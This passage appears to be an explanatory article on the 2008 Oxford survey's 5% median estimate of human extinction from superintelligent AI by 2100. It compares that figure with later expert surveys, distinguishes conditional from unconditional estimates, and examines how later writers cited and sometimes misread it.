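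*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The paper cautions against counting their answers as independent judgments, since they probably reflect training data that includes the expert polls.

### The figures side by side

All results are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Survey | Who answered | Number | Outcome | By when | Assumption about AI | Result |
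|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference attendees | Not reported | Human extinction from superintelligent AI | 2100 | None | 5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Conference attendees | 35 | Extremely bad / existential catastrophe | No date | Human-level AI is created | Described in words |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference groups, Greek AI researchers, highly cited AI authors | 170 | Existential catastrophe | No date | AI able to do most jobs exists | 18% (mean) |
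| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 352 in the survey | Extremely bad, e.g. extinction | No date | AI better at every task exists | 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Researchers on long-term AI questions | 44 | Drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | No date | None | 30% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | 88 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
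| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI experts | 29 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | 1,321 for this question | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | None | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Not stated | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | 2% or 10% |

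### Overall and conditional estimates

The 5% from 2008 and the 5% from 2016 answer different questions, even leaving aside the deadline and the definition of a disaster. The Oxford estimate was unconditional, whereas the researchers in 2016 gave a conditional one, meaning that they had to suppose the technology existed and judge what would follow. If AI of the relevant kind can cause extinction only after it arrives, then for any one person:

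chance of extinction = chance of arrival × chance of extinction given arrival

If a person answered 5% in Oxford and saw a 50% chance of AI arriving by 2100, their estimate of extinction conditional on its arrival was the 10% already mentioned. With a 25% chance of arrival, it was 5% ÷ 0.25, or 20%. Conversely, a conditional estimate of 5% and a 50% chance of arrival give an overall estimate of 2.5%. So a person who answered 5% in Oxford and saw a 50% chance of arrival thought the technology twice as dangerous as someone who answered 5% to a conditional question.

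The Oxford report doesn't estimate the chance that superintelligent AI arrives by 2100, but the 2011 survey offers a rough substitute. Its medians of 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150 imply a chance between 50% and 90% by 2100. Dividing the 5% by that range gives a 5.6% to 10% chance of extinction if superintelligent AI arrives. But the 2011 respondents were attending a conference about AI, and according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, such people probably expect it sooner than comparable experts do. They were also estimating when human-level AI would arrive, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Both points suggest a smaller chance of arrival for the Oxford group, and so a higher conditional figure.

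Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded, so any conversion that relies on them is fragile. In 2016, researchers who were asked directly whether machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a median probability of 10% within 20 years. Others were asked first about several specific occupations and then about the automation of all occupations, and their median for the same period was 0.01%, AI Impacts reports.

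In a follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 supposing that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, about three to four times the 0.225% and 2% they had given for AI without that assumption. The follow-up also defined extinction less precisely, which may explain part of the difference.

By 2026 the correction had become smaller. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. For someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then, a 5% overall estimate of extinction from AI corresponds to a 6.25% chance of extinction if AGI arrives.

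## How the 5% figure has been cited

Some writers who cite the Oxford survey quote its 19% estimate for extinction from any cause, some quote its pandemic estimates, and others quote its 5% estimate for extinction from superintelligent AI. How often each figure is cited can be judged only from examples. A full citation count for the 2008 report would overstate the use of the AI figure, because two prominent papers cite the report without mentioning that figure.

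### The overall and pandemic figures

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses the survey's 19% figure. He writes that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and he cites the survey in a footnote as support. He calls it an informal poll and warns that the respondents' views "are not necessarily representative of the wider expert community", a caveat missing from his and Sandberg's 2008 report. He doesn't repeat that report's warnings about blank answers and cognitive biases, though he does say that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. He also describes the respondents as "mainly academic experts". He co-authored the survey, so he was well placed to know, but the 2008 report has no breakdown of respondents that would let a reader check.

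The footnote's other figure is no more reliable. It comes from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century. Rowe and Beard explain that Stern was looking for the highest discount rate on future benefits that he thought might be justified, so he did not mean the number as a forecast.

Bostrom's argument depends little on either number. He estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth at least 100 million lives. That value is the same whether the risk starts at 19% or at 1%.

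The survey does more work for Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, who ask whether it is worth paying to reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They estimate the risk in three ways. The first takes the survey's extinction medians of 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones. They warn that these were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", partly because the survey did not account for response bias. They then put the medians into a formula:

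cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is $250 billion, the assumed cost of a century of stronger health systems. N is the expected number of extinctions per century, L is the 10¹⁶ life-years that an extinction would destroy, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes, which they set at 1%. Saving a life-year costs 12.5 cents if N is 0.02 and $5 if N is 0.0005. Their other two models, based on laboratory accidents and on past attacks and wars, give between $18 and $1,600 per life-year.

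All of these costs are low, but the calculations give full weight to every future generation. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year, the survey-based cost rises to between $1,300 and $52,000, still below the $100,000 they treat as reasonable for health care in rich countries. The costs from the other two models rise to between $190,000 and $16 million. So only the survey, which they had just called unreliable, makes the spending look better than ordinary health care to a policymaker who cares mainly about the near future.

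### The AI figure

In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong used the survey in *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. They put the chance of an "infinite impact" from AI within 100 years at 0–10%. The term covers human extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. Rowe and Beard list the Oxford survey and a blog post with its comments as the sources for this range.

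For unknown risks, Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 0.1% chance of an infinite impact and a 5% chance of an event that could trigger one. Rowe and Beard found that the survey was the only source for these estimates. But the survey had no row for unknown risks, and the respondents who wrote in "other risks" gave no probabilities for them, so neither number can have come straight from its table. Pamlin and Armstrong also listed the survey among their sources on nanotechnology, yet their 0.01% for an infinite impact is one five-hundredth of the survey's 5% for extinction from nanotech weapons. Both cases support Rowe and Beard's complaint that the method behind the estimates was not transparent.

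Rowe and Beard reproduce the reference with the title "Global catastrophic risks survey civil wars 98.3". The last words seem to come from the survey's table, where the row for all wars, "including civil wars", starts with 98% and 30%. Citation software may have mistaken part of the table for publication details.

Aird (2020) included the survey's medians in a public spreadsheet of estimates. The survey's 5% for AI appears there with figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at about 10%, and James Fodor, who put it at 0.05% over the coming century. Aird warns that the estimates are "unlikely to be very independent", because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's. For example, Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10% has its own row, although the Oxford survey was one of its two sources, so a reader who treats the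 rows as separate evidence would count some of the same evidence twice.

The spreadsheet also has a column of subjective quality weights. The survey's 19% gets a 10, the forecasting site Metaculus gets a 3, and the other weighted estimates of total risk get a 1. A 10 seems generous for a survey with an unknown number of respondents, even if it was given because many people answered. The plain average of the eight estimates that Aird could convert to a common period is 18.2% per century. Applying the weights would give the survey more than half the total weight but lower the average only to about 17.5%.

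In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the economists Noy and Uher (2022) review the dangers of solar flares, super-volcanoes, pandemics and AI. They keep the survey's deadline and the word "informal", but write that the risk of extinction from AI "may be as high as 5%". This makes 5% sound like an upper limit, but it was the median, so at least half of those who answered the question gave 5% or more. They add that this was the highest probability in the survey, without mentioning that nanotech weapons tied with it. They also cite the survey as evidence that AI is the most dangerous of their four subjects, but it gave no estimates for solar flares or volcanoes, so it can support only the comparison with pandemics.

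The Forecasting Research Institute lists the survey's 5% twice in its write-up of AI forecasts from the 2022 tournament, because the survey's medians for two different outcomes were both 5%. The first is in the row for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a note identifies it as the estimate for a billion deaths. It is only a rough match for that row, because the survey counted all deaths from superintelligent AI up to 2100, however slowly they came. The second is in the row for extinction, beside the tournament's own figures of 0.38% and 3%, and matches the survey's extinction median.

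The institute warns in a note that the other forecasts may use different definitions or dates. The table also has rows for nuclear war, but it quotes the survey only for AI and omits the survey's nuclear war estimates of 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. Readers therefore cannot see that the Oxford respondents were also far more worried about nuclear war than the superforecasters were, and may conclude that the two groups disagreed only about AI.

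### The dispute over the deadline

According to Aird's notes, Beard and colleagues wrote in the appendix to their 2020 review that "no time frame was given" for the survey's predictions, including the 5%. Aird thinks this is incorrect but is not certain.

He is right. Sandberg and Bostrom say at the start of their report that they asked for the chance of disasters "of different types before 2100", and they label the last row of their table "Overall risk of extinction prior to 2100". The same date appears on the Future of Humanity Institute's conference website and in their abstract in Oxford University's archive. Rowe and Beard, two of the review's three authors, had also listed the AI figure in 2018 as the probability of extinction "before 2100".

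The table's layout may explain the mistake. Only the row for overall risk includes a date, so someone copying the AI row alone would not see one. The questionnaire, which Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish, could conceivably have been less clear than their description of it, but nothing suggests this.

The deadline matters because a 5% chance that AI will ever wipe out humanity is a lower estimate of the danger than a 5% chance that it will do so by 2100. Dropping the date would also make the survey look more like the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which set no deadline.

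### Carrying the 5% forward to 2026

Almost a fifth of the period that the respondents were asked about has now passed. One way to adjust the figure is to assume that the risk is the same every year. A 5% chance over the 92 years from 2008 then corresponds to a yearly chance of

1 − 0.95^(1/92) ≈ 0.056%

and the chance over the 74 years left before 2100 is

1 − 0.95^(74/92) ≈ 4%.

Aird makes the same assumption when he converts the survey's 19% into 0.23% per year, or 20.5% per century, to compare estimates with different deadlines.

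A constant rate is reasonable for asteroids, which hit the Earth about as often in one century as in the next, but it makes little sense for a technology that did not exist in 2008. It would put about a fifth of the danger between 2008 and 2026. Attendees of the institute's 2011 conference gave a median chance of only 10% that human-level AI would arrive by 2028, so they would presumably have placed most of the danger later. If the Oxford respondents saw no risk before 2026, humanity's survival until then would be no reason to lower their 5% estimate. The survey does not record when they expected the danger, so it does not support 4% over 5% or any figure in between.

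The respondents would also have learned a great deal about AI since 2008. If the respondent whose 5% combined a 50% chance of arrival with a 10% chance of extinction after it now put the chance of arrival at 80% and changed nothing else, their answer would rise to 8%, even though less time is left. If they had also come to think the technology half as dangerous, it would fall to 4%. No formula can adjust for what the respondents have learned, so someone would have to ask them again.

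### Whether to cite it

Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses for estimates like these: predicting a disaster, deciding which dangers to deal with first, and helping people coordinate, which includes drawing attention to a problem. Each needs a different degree of accuracy. They warn that a number produced for one purpose is easy to misuse for another.

The 5% is most useful for drawing attention and as a historical record. It shows that a group of people interested in many kinds of catastrophe already took extinction from AI seriously in 2008, six years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. It also has a clear outcome and date, which many early estimates lack. In Aird's spreadsheet, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says of his 10% that "it's kind of a random number" and that he would give different figures if asked again. Stuart Armstrong's entry is "50, 40, or 33%", and Aird could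 not tell whether it referred only to extinction. Compared with these, a group's median answer to a fairly clear question was useful. Rowe and Beard accept that such surveys can be a first step where there is very little information.

The survey is useful for setting priorities because respondents estimated many risks on one form, and a ranking doesn't have to be as accurate as a forecast. But it ranks nanotech weapons level with AI, which few people in 2026 would do. Anyone who rejects the survey's estimate for nanotechnology needs a reason to trust the same respondents on AI.

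The survey is weakest as a prediction, and later surveys of AI risk have known samples and published questions. Beard and colleagues object that researchers keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist, and argue that this gives the field less reason to improve its estimates. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 also gave medians of 5%, but they were answering different questions, so a writer who lists all three figures can easily give the impression that repeated studies have confirmed one result.
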